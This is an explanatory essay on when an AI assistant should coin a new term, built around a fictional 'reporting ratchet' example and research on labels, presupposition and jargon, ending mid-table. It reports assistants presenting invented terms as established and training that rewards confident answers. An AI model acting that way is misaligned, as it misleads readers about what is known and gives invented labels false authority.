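# When an AI assistant should coin a new term in an explanation

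## What counts as coining a term

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes coin terms, which means they make up a word or phrase during an explanation and use it as though it were already in common use. People do this constantly, and much ordinary vocabulary began this way. But someone reading an assistant's answer can have trouble telling whether a whole field uses a term or the assistant has just made it up.

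In a fictional exchange, a manager asks an assistant why the team's weekly reports keep getting longer. The assistant answers, "That's the reporting ratchet. The way out is to reset the baseline."

The manager now has a name for the problem but could take it in at least three ways, because the answer would read the same in each case. The "reporting ratchet" could be a known effect that researchers on organisations have described and perhaps measured, which would make it worth looking up before the next staff meeting. It could be adapted from the "ratchet effect", a term economists and sociologists use for something that moves easily in one direction and resists moving back. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman applied that idea in 1961 to British public spending, which ratcheted up after crises. Or the assistant may have just made up the term, as is the case here, since the phrase was invented for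 this example.

Recognizing that the term is borrowed doesn't tell a reader which meaning is intended, because economists use "ratchet effect" in more than one sense. In the public-spending sense, reports grow because adding a section is easy and removing one is hard. In the planning sense, managers learn to hide what they could produce because the planner sets next year's target from this year's output. Applied to reports, this would mean that this week's report becomes the least anyone will accept next week, so a team would hold material back, which if anything would make reports shorter. "Reset the baseline" fits both senses. A manager who looks up the ratchet effect could easily come away with an explanation that the assistant never gave.

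### The four forms of a coined term

A coined term is a word, compound, abbreviation or new sense of an old word that the writer made up and that has no established use with that meaning. An established term has a shared meaning in some community, and a reader can look it up.

"Some community" can be small or large, so a term can be more or less established. Linguists put new words on a scale that runs from the nonce word, made for a single occasion, through words that only a small group repeats, to the neologism, which the wider public has accepted. If the manager's team talks about the reporting ratchet for six months and writes down what it means, the phrase will be an established term inside the team, but an outsider who looks it up will still find nothing. An assistant's coinage usually starts as a nonce word.

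Most research on new words studies ones that have already caught on. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020–2023, using search trends to help find those that had spread. It sorted them into words for new concepts ("long covid"), blends of existing parts ("doomscrolling") and old words with a new meaning ("ice", for a petrol or diesel car in an electric car's charging spot). *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese neologisms, also separates new words from existing words with new meanings. Most terms an assistant invents have not caught on, but the same distinctions are useful for them. The form of a new term matters to readers mostly because it affects what they find when they look it up.

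A new word is the easiest kind of coined term to notice. If the assistant had blamed "reportflation", the manager would have seen at once that the word was odd, and a search would probably have found little.

A new compound, like "reporting ratchet", is a harder case because every part of it is in the dictionary. tropes.fyi's *Invented Concept Labels*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI writing habits, describes a common way of forming these compounds, which is to add an abstract noun for a problem to a word from the subject at hand, as in "supervision paradox" or "acceleration trap". The familiar parts make it easy to guess at a meaning, but the guess can be badly wrong. An "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer is unsafe and needs help, but when Zheng and colleagues asked language models to define real neologisms, one answer described it as a cocktail of whiskey and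 cream. A human reader who works from the parts alone can make the same kind of mistake.

Readers are even less likely to notice a new term when it is an old word used in a new sense. Suppose the assistant uses "sediment" for old paragraphs that nobody has removed from a report. A manager who looks the word up will find only its ordinary meaning, and has just the assistant's one answer from which to work out the new one. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, had 12.8 million documents to search when they built a lexicon of 4,271 Korean neologisms. They still left out new senses, because one can observe when a new form first appears but cannot reliably date when a new sense settles.

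An unexplained abbreviation also counts as a new term. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* includes a complaint from a programmer whose application had a term "initialVerification", which Claude began writing as "IV" everywhere. "Intravenous? Roman 4?" the programmer asked. Readers who look up a new abbreviation tend to find too many meanings, none of them right. Shortening also removes what they would need to guess the meaning. For example, the Korean word 갑분싸, "sudden awkward silence", keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

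Models may readily coin abbreviations. Kim and colleagues tested whether models coin terms without being told to. They took Korean neologisms whose origins they could verify and rebuilt the setting of each one: a community, a description of the thing without its name, a cast of characters, and a reason to explain the situation to outsiders. Four agents running on the same model interacted over twelve episodes. Each agent was then asked separately whether a name had emerged, and a second model judged whether at least two agents had arrived at the same one. Groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3 Flash formed a shared name in every scenario, while groups running on the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Across thirteen proprietary models, groups formed a shared name in an average of 68.9% of scenarios. The groups favoured abbreviations, whereas single models given the components of a word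 often formed it the same way the human coiners had.

So current models do coin terms without being told to. The study by Kim and colleagues does not show how often they do this in ordinary explanations, because the researchers chose situations in which people had already come up with a name, and the agents talked mainly to each other.

### Unfamiliar, overused and misapplied terms

When readers complain that an assistant makes up words, the words are often existing terms they don't know. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer science professor Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding assistants, which includes phrases such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Deng, who built a translator for it, realised on looking more closely that many of the words already existed in some technical field and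 were just less familiar to him. A manager is even less likely to be able to tell which words are new.

An established term that the reader does not know needs a definition. For "idempotent", one clause is enough to say that an operation gives the same result however many times it runs. If the assistant flagged the word as its own, nonstandard term, it would mislead the reader and discourage them from looking the word up in a programming reference.

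A term is overused when it appears too often, even if the reader knows it. "Blast radius" is an engineering term for how much breaks if a change goes wrong, and a reader who understands it may still be tired of it by the tenth time. The writer can fix this by varying the wording, preferably with plainer words. Just banning the term can backfire. When mcp.directory put "blast radius" on a list of forbidden words, Claude wrote "impact surface" instead, replacing a term the reader could look up with one it seems to have coined.

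A misapplied term needs correcting. According to the same programmer, Claude wrote "clique" where "group" would do. In ordinary English a clique is a small, exclusive circle, and in the mathematics of networks it is a set of points that all connect directly to each other. A reader who knows either meaning will infer something about the group that Claude had no reason to claim. Claude should have written "group", since adding a definition would only make this worse.

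Only the coined term calls for a flag, and it usually needs a definition as well.

People mix these cases up even when they try to separate them. The mcp.directory article lists "blast radius" and "load-bearing" among compounds that Claude "genuinely invents", but its glossary describes "blast radius" as a real engineering term. A term can also fall into several categories at once. "Load-bearing", borrowed from construction to describe a part that the rest depends on, is established and, by many accounts, overused. It is also misapplied when it describes a trivial piece of code, because nothing depends on that code.

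The least clear distinction is between misapplying a term and using an old word in a new sense. One could ask a human author what they meant to do, but with an assistant it is more practical to check whether a correct word already exists. If the assistant writes "clique" where "group" is correct, "clique" is an error to fix. If no ordinary word covers paragraphs that survive in a report because nobody remembers why they are there, "sediment" may be worth keeping, with a note that the usage is the assistant's own.

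### How assistants are trained and instructed

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next in a sequence of words. In the first of two training stages described in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, the model learns to make those predictions from a very large body of existing text, up to a cutoff date. This procedure does not record where a phrase came from. "Ratchet effect" and "reporting ratchet" are both plausible sequences of words, but only "ratchet effect" is an established term in the literature.

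The second stage typically relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates their ratings, or from tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

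Developers can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. These instructions can address individual words. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an instruction in the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

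Hallucination usually means fluent model output that states something false or unsupported as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; the Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials.

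Coining a term is not in itself hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from creativity, which produces something new without necessarily violating accuracy, and a new name for a real pattern can count as creativity. If the assistant had told the manager that "organisational psychologists call this the reporting ratchet", it would clearly have been hallucinating. What it actually said, "That's the reporting ratchet", is harder to classify. The sentence makes no false statement about any field, so a check that looks only for false statements could pass it, but the definite article and confident tone suggest that such a thing was already established.

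Instead of giving a hallucinated answer, a model can abstain by saying that it does not know something or that a thing does not seem to exist. For PGGB, Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" or a request for more context would have been appropriate. The grading instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also count a reply as abstention if it challenges a mistaken assumption in the question, for instance when someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. If the manager asked a second assistant for the research on the reporting ratchet, a good reply would say that no established term of that name seems to exist, and perhaps mention the ratchet effect. Researchers test models with made-up terms in much the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain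 when it is uncertain.

Abstention applies when the user introduces the doubtful term. When the assistant introduces it, there are three separate questions: whether the term is needed, whether the reader knows whose term it is, and whether the reader knows what it means. "Reporting ratchet", for example, may be unnecessary if "people add sections and nobody removes them" is enough. If the assistant writes "I'll call this the reporting ratchet" without explaining the mechanism, the manager knows who coined the term but may not understand it. The manager may also understand the mechanism but tell a director that the ratchet is a recognised effect, because the assistant never said it had coined the term.

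## When a new term helps the reader

Names are most useful for things that people discuss again and again. Before "long covid" caught on, a patient had to describe months of symptoms after an infection and hope that the doctor had heard of similar cases. Afterward, the patient could use the name with a doctor and search for it online to find other people with the same illness.

An assistant that gives the manager a name for the growing reports could help in the same way. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by studying whether labels help people learn new categories and how two people settle on a shared name for something. None of these experiments used a term coined by an AI assistant, so applying their results to assistants takes some inference.

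### Do labels help people learn?

In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) showed adults pictures of aliens and asked them to decide which to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, participants learned whether they were right, and some also got a nonsense name for that kind of alien, such as "leebish". The name added no information, because the feedback had already revealed which kind of alien it was, but the participants who got names learned to tell the two kinds apart faster. In a second experiment, a nonverbal cue gave no such advantage.

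The finding may not hold up. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) repeated the second experiment online, again comparing spoken and written labels with no label and with a non-linguistic cue. This time, people who received labels did not learn faster.

Labels may help people learn categories in some tasks and not others. Mertens and Colunga (2024) compared an easier task with a harder one in *Labels aid in the more difficult of two category learning tasks*, and labels helped in the harder one. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model that could explain such mixed results. In the model, a label leads people to expect a certain kind of category. They learn faster if the real category matches the expectation and more slowly if it doesn't.

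The same thing could plausibly happen in an explanation. "Ratchet" suggests a mechanism that moves one way and locks. If the reports are growing because the team has taken on more projects, a manager with that picture in mind will look for old sections to delete and find few.

The participants in these experiments also saw many examples and got feedback as they went. Someone reading an assistant's answer may get a name and no examples. So even if labels help people learn categories, the experiments only weakly support adding a new name to a short explanation.

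### Names that two people work out together

There is better evidence that names save effort in conversation. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 cards. Each card showed an abstract figure made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student had the cards in a set order and had to explain to the other how to arrange theirs the same way. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

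Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The shorter descriptions worked, since the error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%.

But the director and matcher had to agree on these names. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher hesitated, and said "Okay" only after the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down. Matchers accepted the director's description straight away for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the sixth, because by then the pairs had already agreed on most of the names.

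Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this with writing for distant readers, who cannot show hesitation or ask questions. They also cite a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which people shortened their descriptions over time only if the listener could reply.

Unlike someone reading a book, the manager could ask, "What do you mean by ratchet?" But the assistant used the name as if they had already agreed on it, and many people would read on without asking. In conversation, moving on normally counts as accepting what the other person said, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who moves on may have misunderstood without realising it, or may be pretending to understand. An assistant therefore can't conclude from the manager's silence that the manager understood the term.

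Names that people have agreed on also lose much of their value when a new person joins. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), 32 directors played six rounds with one partner and then started again with a second. The second partners differed in where they had been during the first game.

| Second partner during the first game | Director's words per figure, last round with first partner | Director's words per figure, first round with second partner |
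|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard everything but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Was in another room doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Directors used the most words with partners who had heard all the names but never seen the figures. Those partners did no better than newcomers, and on this measure they did worse. Someone who keeps seeing a label in an assistant's answers without learning what it refers to is in much the same position. If the manager forwards the answer to a company director, that director is a newcomer even if the manager understood every word.

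People also tend to stick with a name once they have agreed on it. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, had pairs match pictures of everyday objects. If the set contained several shoes, a pair might settle on "pennyloafer" for one. They often kept saying "pennyloafer" when it was the only shoe left and "shoe" would have been enough. Speakers who switched to a new partner were less likely to keep the old name. Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact, since the speaker proposes a way of seeing the object and the partner can turn it down.

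An assistant should generally use the term the user already uses. If a manager has been complaining about "report creep", the assistant should say "report creep" too. A new name would have to be much better to justify making the manager learn a second one for the same problem.

### When existing words don't fit

The names so far have only shortened descriptions people could already give. The case for a new word is stronger when existing words would be inaccurate.

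*The Meaning of Pragmatism* (Haack, 2009) traces a good example from biology. In 1869 Friedrich Miescher found a substance in cell nuclei that was not a protein. No existing word fit it, so he coined "nuclein". Twenty years later Richard Altmann purified it, noticed that it was acidic and named it "nucleic acid". The term "DNA" followed in 1944. Scientists could use each name to describe new findings about the substance, and what they meant by it grew as they learned more.

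Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers who study AI are in a position like Miescher's. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have been responding to a pattern on the board for which people had no concept or word.

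Familiar words can also hide such differences. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather label the machine's version "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

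Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can describe anything with existing ones. They ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house". Describing one every time would be slow, and nobody could form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

Little of this applies to the manager's question. Growing reports are a human problem, and ordinary English can describe it in seven words, "people add sections and nobody removes them." The point about "house" does apply to everyday explanation, but everyone knows "house" and uses it all the time, while a label that appears once in a chat is neither familiar nor reused.

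A researcher who writes "sentiment" with a small M knows that the label is new and takes it as a warning. A new label may have the opposite effect on an ordinary reader. A manager who reads "the reporting ratchet", with no note that the term is new, could assume that experts already understand the problem.

Hewitt and colleagues observe that successful words are neither too specific nor too general, which is useful for any explanation. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one person's table would hardly ever come up, and "thing" covers almost everything. But they are describing words that survived because people kept finding uses for them, and an assistant's new term has not been tested that way.

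A word may also make sense to a model and to nobody else. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a model that offered "lack" as a synonym for a made-up word that researchers had trained it to associate with very short answers. The model did reply tersely when asked for "a lack answer", but few people would guess that meaning.

Everyday explanations sometimes need a new word. Suppose a company's software files two kinds of complaint under "delivery problem", and the assistant finds that they have different causes. The shared label hides this difference, so giving each kind its own name would help the company fix both.

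### What a new term costs

A new term is one more thing for the reader to remember. History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Rule 19 for history of philosophy* warns that every new term, abbreviation or tag makes a text harder to follow. Its example is a book with so many numbered propositions that readers had to keep flipping to a several-page appendix that listed them. This is one experienced reader's opinion, but most people who have read a technical manual will recognise the problem.

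Forgetting an established term such as "idempotent" is less serious, because the reader can look it up. A manager who forgets what the assistant meant by "reporting ratchet", a term it coined, can only scroll back through the chat, and may find that the assistant never explained it.

The manager may also miss useful research. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, found that people trying to improve something tend to look for things to add and overlook things they could remove. That could well be part of why the reports keep growing. Searching for "reporting ratchet" would not lead the manager to this paper, but searching for a sentence about people overlooking what they could remove might.

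In return for these costs, a label is supposed to save words. A simple count, with numbers made up for illustration, shows how often it must come up before it does. Writing out a phrase of *p* words *n* times takes *np* words. A label of *l* words takes *nl* words for the same number of uses, plus *d* extra words to flag and define it. If the label is shorter than the phrase, it saves words when

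*np* > *d* + *nl*, which is the same as *n* > *d* / (*p* − *l*).

The phrase "habit of adding sections to reports without ever taking old ones out" has 12 words, and the label "reporting ratchet" has 2, so each use of the label saves 10 words. If flagging and defining the label takes 25 more words, it saves words overall from the third use, when the total is 31 words against 36 for the phrase. At the second use, the label still takes more words, 29 against 24.

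This count overstates the label's benefit, because it assumes the writer would otherwise write out the 12-word phrase three times. Most writers would use it once and then say "this habit", which is as short as "reporting ratchet". Compared with that, the label takes 15 more words, however often the idea comes up. The label is worth having only where "this habit" would be unclear, perhaps because the text discusses several habits or last mentioned this one two pages ago.

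The count also favors unexplained labels. If the assistant leaves out the flag and the definition, *d* is zero and the label saves words from its first use. Anyone who judges an explanation only by its length will therefore prefer the version the reader can't understand.

The count's biggest omission is the reader's memory. In the example, using the label ten times saves 75 words. A reader who forgets what it means and rereads the 25 words of flag and definition three times loses that whole saving, and also spends time finding them. The count also treats each term separately. Five labels might each save words, but a reader who has to keep track of all five at once may well give up.

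### Older rules for coining terms

In his 1903 essay "The Ethics of Terminology", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out the rules for terms he meant to follow in his own work. He writes that "every new scientific conception should receive a new word", in a passage quoted in the Lyceum Institute's *The Ethics of New Terminology* (2024). Whoever introduces the idea should supply the word, but must first know the field's existing terms and their history well.

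His rules were therefore to use existing philosophical terms in their proper senses wherever they fitted, and to avoid turning everyday words into technical ones. If an idea differed even slightly from those that already had suitable names, he would invent a term for it, after checking that the term suited the idea and did not interfere with an existing one. He would then consider himself almost as bound by the term as if someone else had introduced it.

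An earlier draft of the rules, written in 1902 and transcribed on FromThePage, is stricter about unnecessary terms. In it, Peirce refuses to recognise terms that are "substantially superfluous", but he allows replacing an existing term so unsuitable that it holds philosophy back.

Peirce's best-known term shows why he worried about this. According to Haack, he used "pragmatism" in conversation in the early 1870s but did not dare print it in his new sense, because in everyday English it meant something like being a busybody. William James put it into print in 1898 and said he would interpret the idea more broadly than Peirce did. Other writers stretched it further. In 1905 Peirce renamed his own version "pragmaticism", which he hoped was ugly enough that nobody would steal it.

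The 2009 edition of ISO 704, *Terminology work*, an international standard for professional terminologists, lists several principles for forming terms. A term should be transparent, so that readers can work out at least part of its meaning from its form, and consistent with related terms. It should also be short, linguistically correct and free of misleading associations, and people should be able to form other words from it. The standard recommends native words over borrowed ones and advises against changing well-established terms, even badly formed ones, without a compelling reason.

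Peirce wanted his new terms to look technical so that nobody would mistake them for ordinary words, while ISO 704 recommends terms that readers can partly understand on sight. A term that readers can partly understand is usually more helpful in an assistant's answer, because the reader has only that answer to learn it from. But readers can easily mistake a compound of familiar words for an established term, so telling them it is new matters more than it does for a strange-looking word.

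They agree that anyone who wants to coin a term should first check whether an established one already exists. A person who knows a field well can often do this from memory. An assistant has seen more technical vocabulary than any person, but its training data did not label which phrases were established, so it may need to run a search.

### Four conditions for coining a term

Together, the evidence and the older rules suggest that an assistant should coin a term only if all of these are true:

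- No established term fits, and the closest ones would mislead the reader.
- The idea comes up repeatedly, in places where "this" or a plain noun would be unclear.
- The assistant can state what the term covers and what it leaves out.
- The reader will have a use for the name, such as following a long explanation or discussing the idea with other people.

Nobody has tested these conditions as a set, and the second and fourth require judgement. They still rule out many coined terms, including the one in the manager's chat.

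"Reporting ratchet" does badly on the first condition. Economics already has the term "ratchet effect", and its public-spending sense is close to what the assistant seems to mean. Readers could also confuse the new label with the planning sense.

The term also appears only once, in a two-sentence answer, so naming the idea doesn't make the answer shorter. And the assistant never says what "reporting ratchet" covers. A section added because of a new regulation might count if the problem is that nobody removes old sections, but probably doesn't if the problem is that each report becomes the minimum for the next. The manager can't tell which problem the assistant means, and would need to know in order to "reset the baseline".

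The manager might have a use for a name, for example in a staff meeting, but that alone doesn't justify coining one. A better answer would have been: "People keep adding sections and nobody removes them. You could cut any section that no one has asked about in the last month." The assistant can still use the image as a comparison: "Your reports work like a ratchet, because it's easy to add a section and hard to remove one." This gives the manager the same picture without suggesting that the problem has an official name.

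New terms could help if the manager asked for something longer, such as a ten-page guide to cutting paperwork. Some documents are too long because nobody deletes old material, and others because the work has grown. The guide would need to refer to each kind many times, and "these documents" would soon be ambiguous. "Reporting ratchet" would still be a poor choice, because of the economic term and because the guide also covers forms and meeting agendas. "Cluttered documents" and "documents with more to cover" are plain enough to need only a short explanation each, and nobody would mistake them for the names of research findings.

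### When the user asks for a name

The conditions don't apply when the user asks the assistant to make up a name. If the manager writes, "Give me a catchy name for this so the team remembers it," "the reporting ratchet" is a good suggestion. The manager has decided a name would be useful and knows the assistant is inventing one. The manager can also reject it or ask for five more, so the exchange is a bit like the one between a director and a matcher.

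The assistant should still mention any clash it knows of between the new name and an existing term. A manager who puts "the reporting ratchet" on a slide would want to know that an economist in the audience may think of something else. If the name is going into a document, the document should explain it, because the manager's colleagues won't have seen the request.

When a user asks "What should we call this?", the assistant can coin a term, but a user who asks "What is this called?" wants an established one, probably to look it up. If the assistant doesn't know of one, it should say so and describe the problem in plain words. It can then offer to make up a name.

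## How an invented label gains false authority and precision

Suppose the manager asks why the most experienced people on the team spend their days correcting everyone else's work, and the assistant replies, "The supervision paradox is hitting your senior staff hardest." The assistant is making a claim about the senior staff, but it is also assuming that the supervision paradox exists.

### What the grammar takes for granted

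Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted without stating it. The usual test is whether the assumption survives when you deny the sentence or turn it into a question. "The supervision paradox isn't hitting your senior staff" and "Is the supervision paradox hitting your senior staff?" both still assume that the paradox exists. Much of this effect comes from the word "the". If the assistant had written "Your team may have a supervision paradox", it would at least have presented the paradox as open to discussion.

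Presuppositions usually save time. When a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister at four", people who didn't know about the sister assume that she exists. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in his 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game". On his account, if someone says something that needs a presupposition, the presupposition comes into force, within limits, as long as nobody objects. This is sensible with a colleague, who knows whether the presupposition is true. It works less well when an assistant has just coined a term like "supervision paradox", because nobody has checked that the term refers to anything.

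Objecting is also harder than it looks. A manager who replies "No, that's wrong" only denies that the senior staff have it worst, without questioning whether the paradox exists. To question that, the manager has to ask what the paradox is, which can feel like admitting ignorance of something everyone else knows.

Lewis described how conversation works, but he did not measure how often people accept a presupposition without noticing. In closely related work, psychologists have measured how much a name adds to an otherwise identical explanation.

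### Names that pass for explanations

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the chorus applauds him. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether real people also find this kind of explanation satisfying.

In each of three experiments, 160 adults in the United States each read one story about someone behaving oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation with a name the researchers had made up for the tendency, "Depathapy". Participants then rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7.

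| Wording of the explanation | Average rating with "Depathapy" | Average rating without a name |
|---|---|---|
| "a tendency to…" | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| "a condition that is defined by a tendency to…" | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| "a condition that causes a tendency to…" | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 5% in the second, which is modest but a lot for one meaningless word. In the third, where participants were told that there was a hidden cause but not what it was, the name's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name hints at a hidden cause, so it adds little once people are told outright that there is one.

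In the first experiment, people who saw the name also blamed the character less, with an average of 4.55 against 5.40. Similarly, a manager who thinks the team "has" a reporting ratchet may not ask who keeps requesting new sections.

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation. It did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause, which counts against the idea that names make explanations more satisfying by implying one. They suggest that people learn from the name what kind of thing they are reading about, in this case an illness.

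They also asked 133 students to read a story and recall it a week later. Of the 68 who had seen the word "depathapy", only 5 mentioned it. But 72% of that group described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of those who had seen no name. So people can forget a label and keep the impression it gave them. After a week, the manager might be unable to look up the phrase because they have forgotten it, but still feel that the team has a known problem.

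These stories all described behaviour that resembles a mental disorder, and people expect disorders to have names and causes. Giffin and colleagues caution that the effect may not extend to other kinds of category, and these experiments did not test it on subjects like office paperwork.

### Names that a community uses

Giffin and colleagues did not tell participants who used the word "Depathapy". In experiments first published in 2018, Hemmatian and Sloman's *Explaining without Information* tested how knowing who uses a name affects people's judgement of an explanation. People judged explanations to be worse when the name was not in common use, even when it was just another word for the thing it was supposed to explain, and even when a group of experts had coined it. In the last two experiments, most participants could not report that common use had affected their judgement.

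Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, did the same with medical diagnoses. In one scenario, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one of them answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, mental health experts generally accept that name. In the other, the two colleagues found no earlier record and made up the name themselves. Both versions add that nothing else is known about perreptophobia, but people still thought the accepted name answered the question better.

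In another experiment, researchers told participants that the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no shared cause. Participants acknowledged this, yet they still believed more strongly in a shared cause when the name was in common use. Mental health professionals gave uninformative names low ratings overall, but they too preferred names in common use. When the researchers drew attention to the comparison, the professionals' preference disappeared, but laypeople's did not.

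These experiments are the closest evidence on false authority. Saying that the two colleagues made up the name in effect flags it as invented, and the name explained less when it was flagged. An assistant that writes "the supervision paradox" without saying it invented the term lets readers assume that a whole field uses it. It is unknown how many readers assume this, because the scenarios always said who used the name.

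A name alone may not make people think that experts recognise a concept. In Giffin and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the name "Depathapy" were not significantly more likely than those who saw no name to think that experts recognised the disorder (average ratings of 4.59 and 4.24). In an assistant's answer, a confident tone and a few real technical terms nearby may do more than the name to suggest that an invented term comes from an established field.

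A label's authority also depends on which community seems to use it. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports four experiments with supporters of the two main American parties. Participants found circular explanations more informative if either party's supporters used the label than if nobody did, and they found labels from their own side more persuasive. If that carries over to professions, a false claim such as "organisational psychologists call this the supervision paradox" would impress a manager who respects organisational psychologists.

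### Technical wording in weak explanations

In the best-known experiments on technical wording, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of each. One of these findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just repeats the finding. The neuroscience version added that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes such additions as irrelevant mainly because they restate in neuroscience terms what the reader has already been told.

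*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

Bennett and McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a small but reliable effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing a text was. This matters for an assistant's answers because a reader can find an answer satisfying and still not act on it.

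Väth and colleagues had used one of the original items in a university class for years and kept getting a different pattern. On a scale from −2 to 2, their 887 students gave the good explanation an average of 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way. In their online study of 430 people, neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect, in which jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry, improves ratings of a biology explanation. They did not find it in three experiments registered in advance. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time.

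The quality of the explanation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and compared circular explanations with fuller ones. In one circular explanation, food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases through "chemical transformations". The jargon version used "hydrolysis and acidogenesis", terms that are uninformative to most people.

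In the first experiment, adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Adding it to complete explanations, which set out each step from cause to effect, made no detectable difference. Replacing plain words in a complete explanation with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for both kinds of explanation, so perceived expertise cannot fully explain the higher satisfaction with circular ones.

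Two of the experiments come close to testing coined terms. Cruz and Lombrozo replaced the real jargon with invented words, such as "dryholysis" and "egenacidosis", after searching online to check that they had no meaning. People still found circular explanations more satisfying with the invented words than without them, even when the explanation appeared as a social media post. But these words look like chemistry, and a reader may not take "supervision paradox" for technical language because it combines two common words.

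The effect shrank when people tried to write their own version of the explanation. Afterward, they lowered their satisfaction with the jargon versions by 0.42 points. Among the better explanations that people wrote after reading jargon, only 22% still contained any. The manager could likewise try explaining the supervision paradox to a colleague without using the phrase. If the manager then has nothing to say, the phrase was probably standing in for an explanation.

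### Invented precision

Invented precision is the mistaken impression that someone has defined or measured a thing more exactly than they have. Here is a short passage an assistant might write to the manager, with every term and number made up for this example:

> Your team is in a Type 2 Reporting Ratchet. Once Legacy Content passes the 40% threshold, a report enters the Skim Zone and loses about a third of its readers.

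Each detail suggests work that nobody did.

| Wording | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Capital letters in "Legacy Content" and "Skim Zone" | Someone has defined these terms well enough for two people to apply them in the same way |
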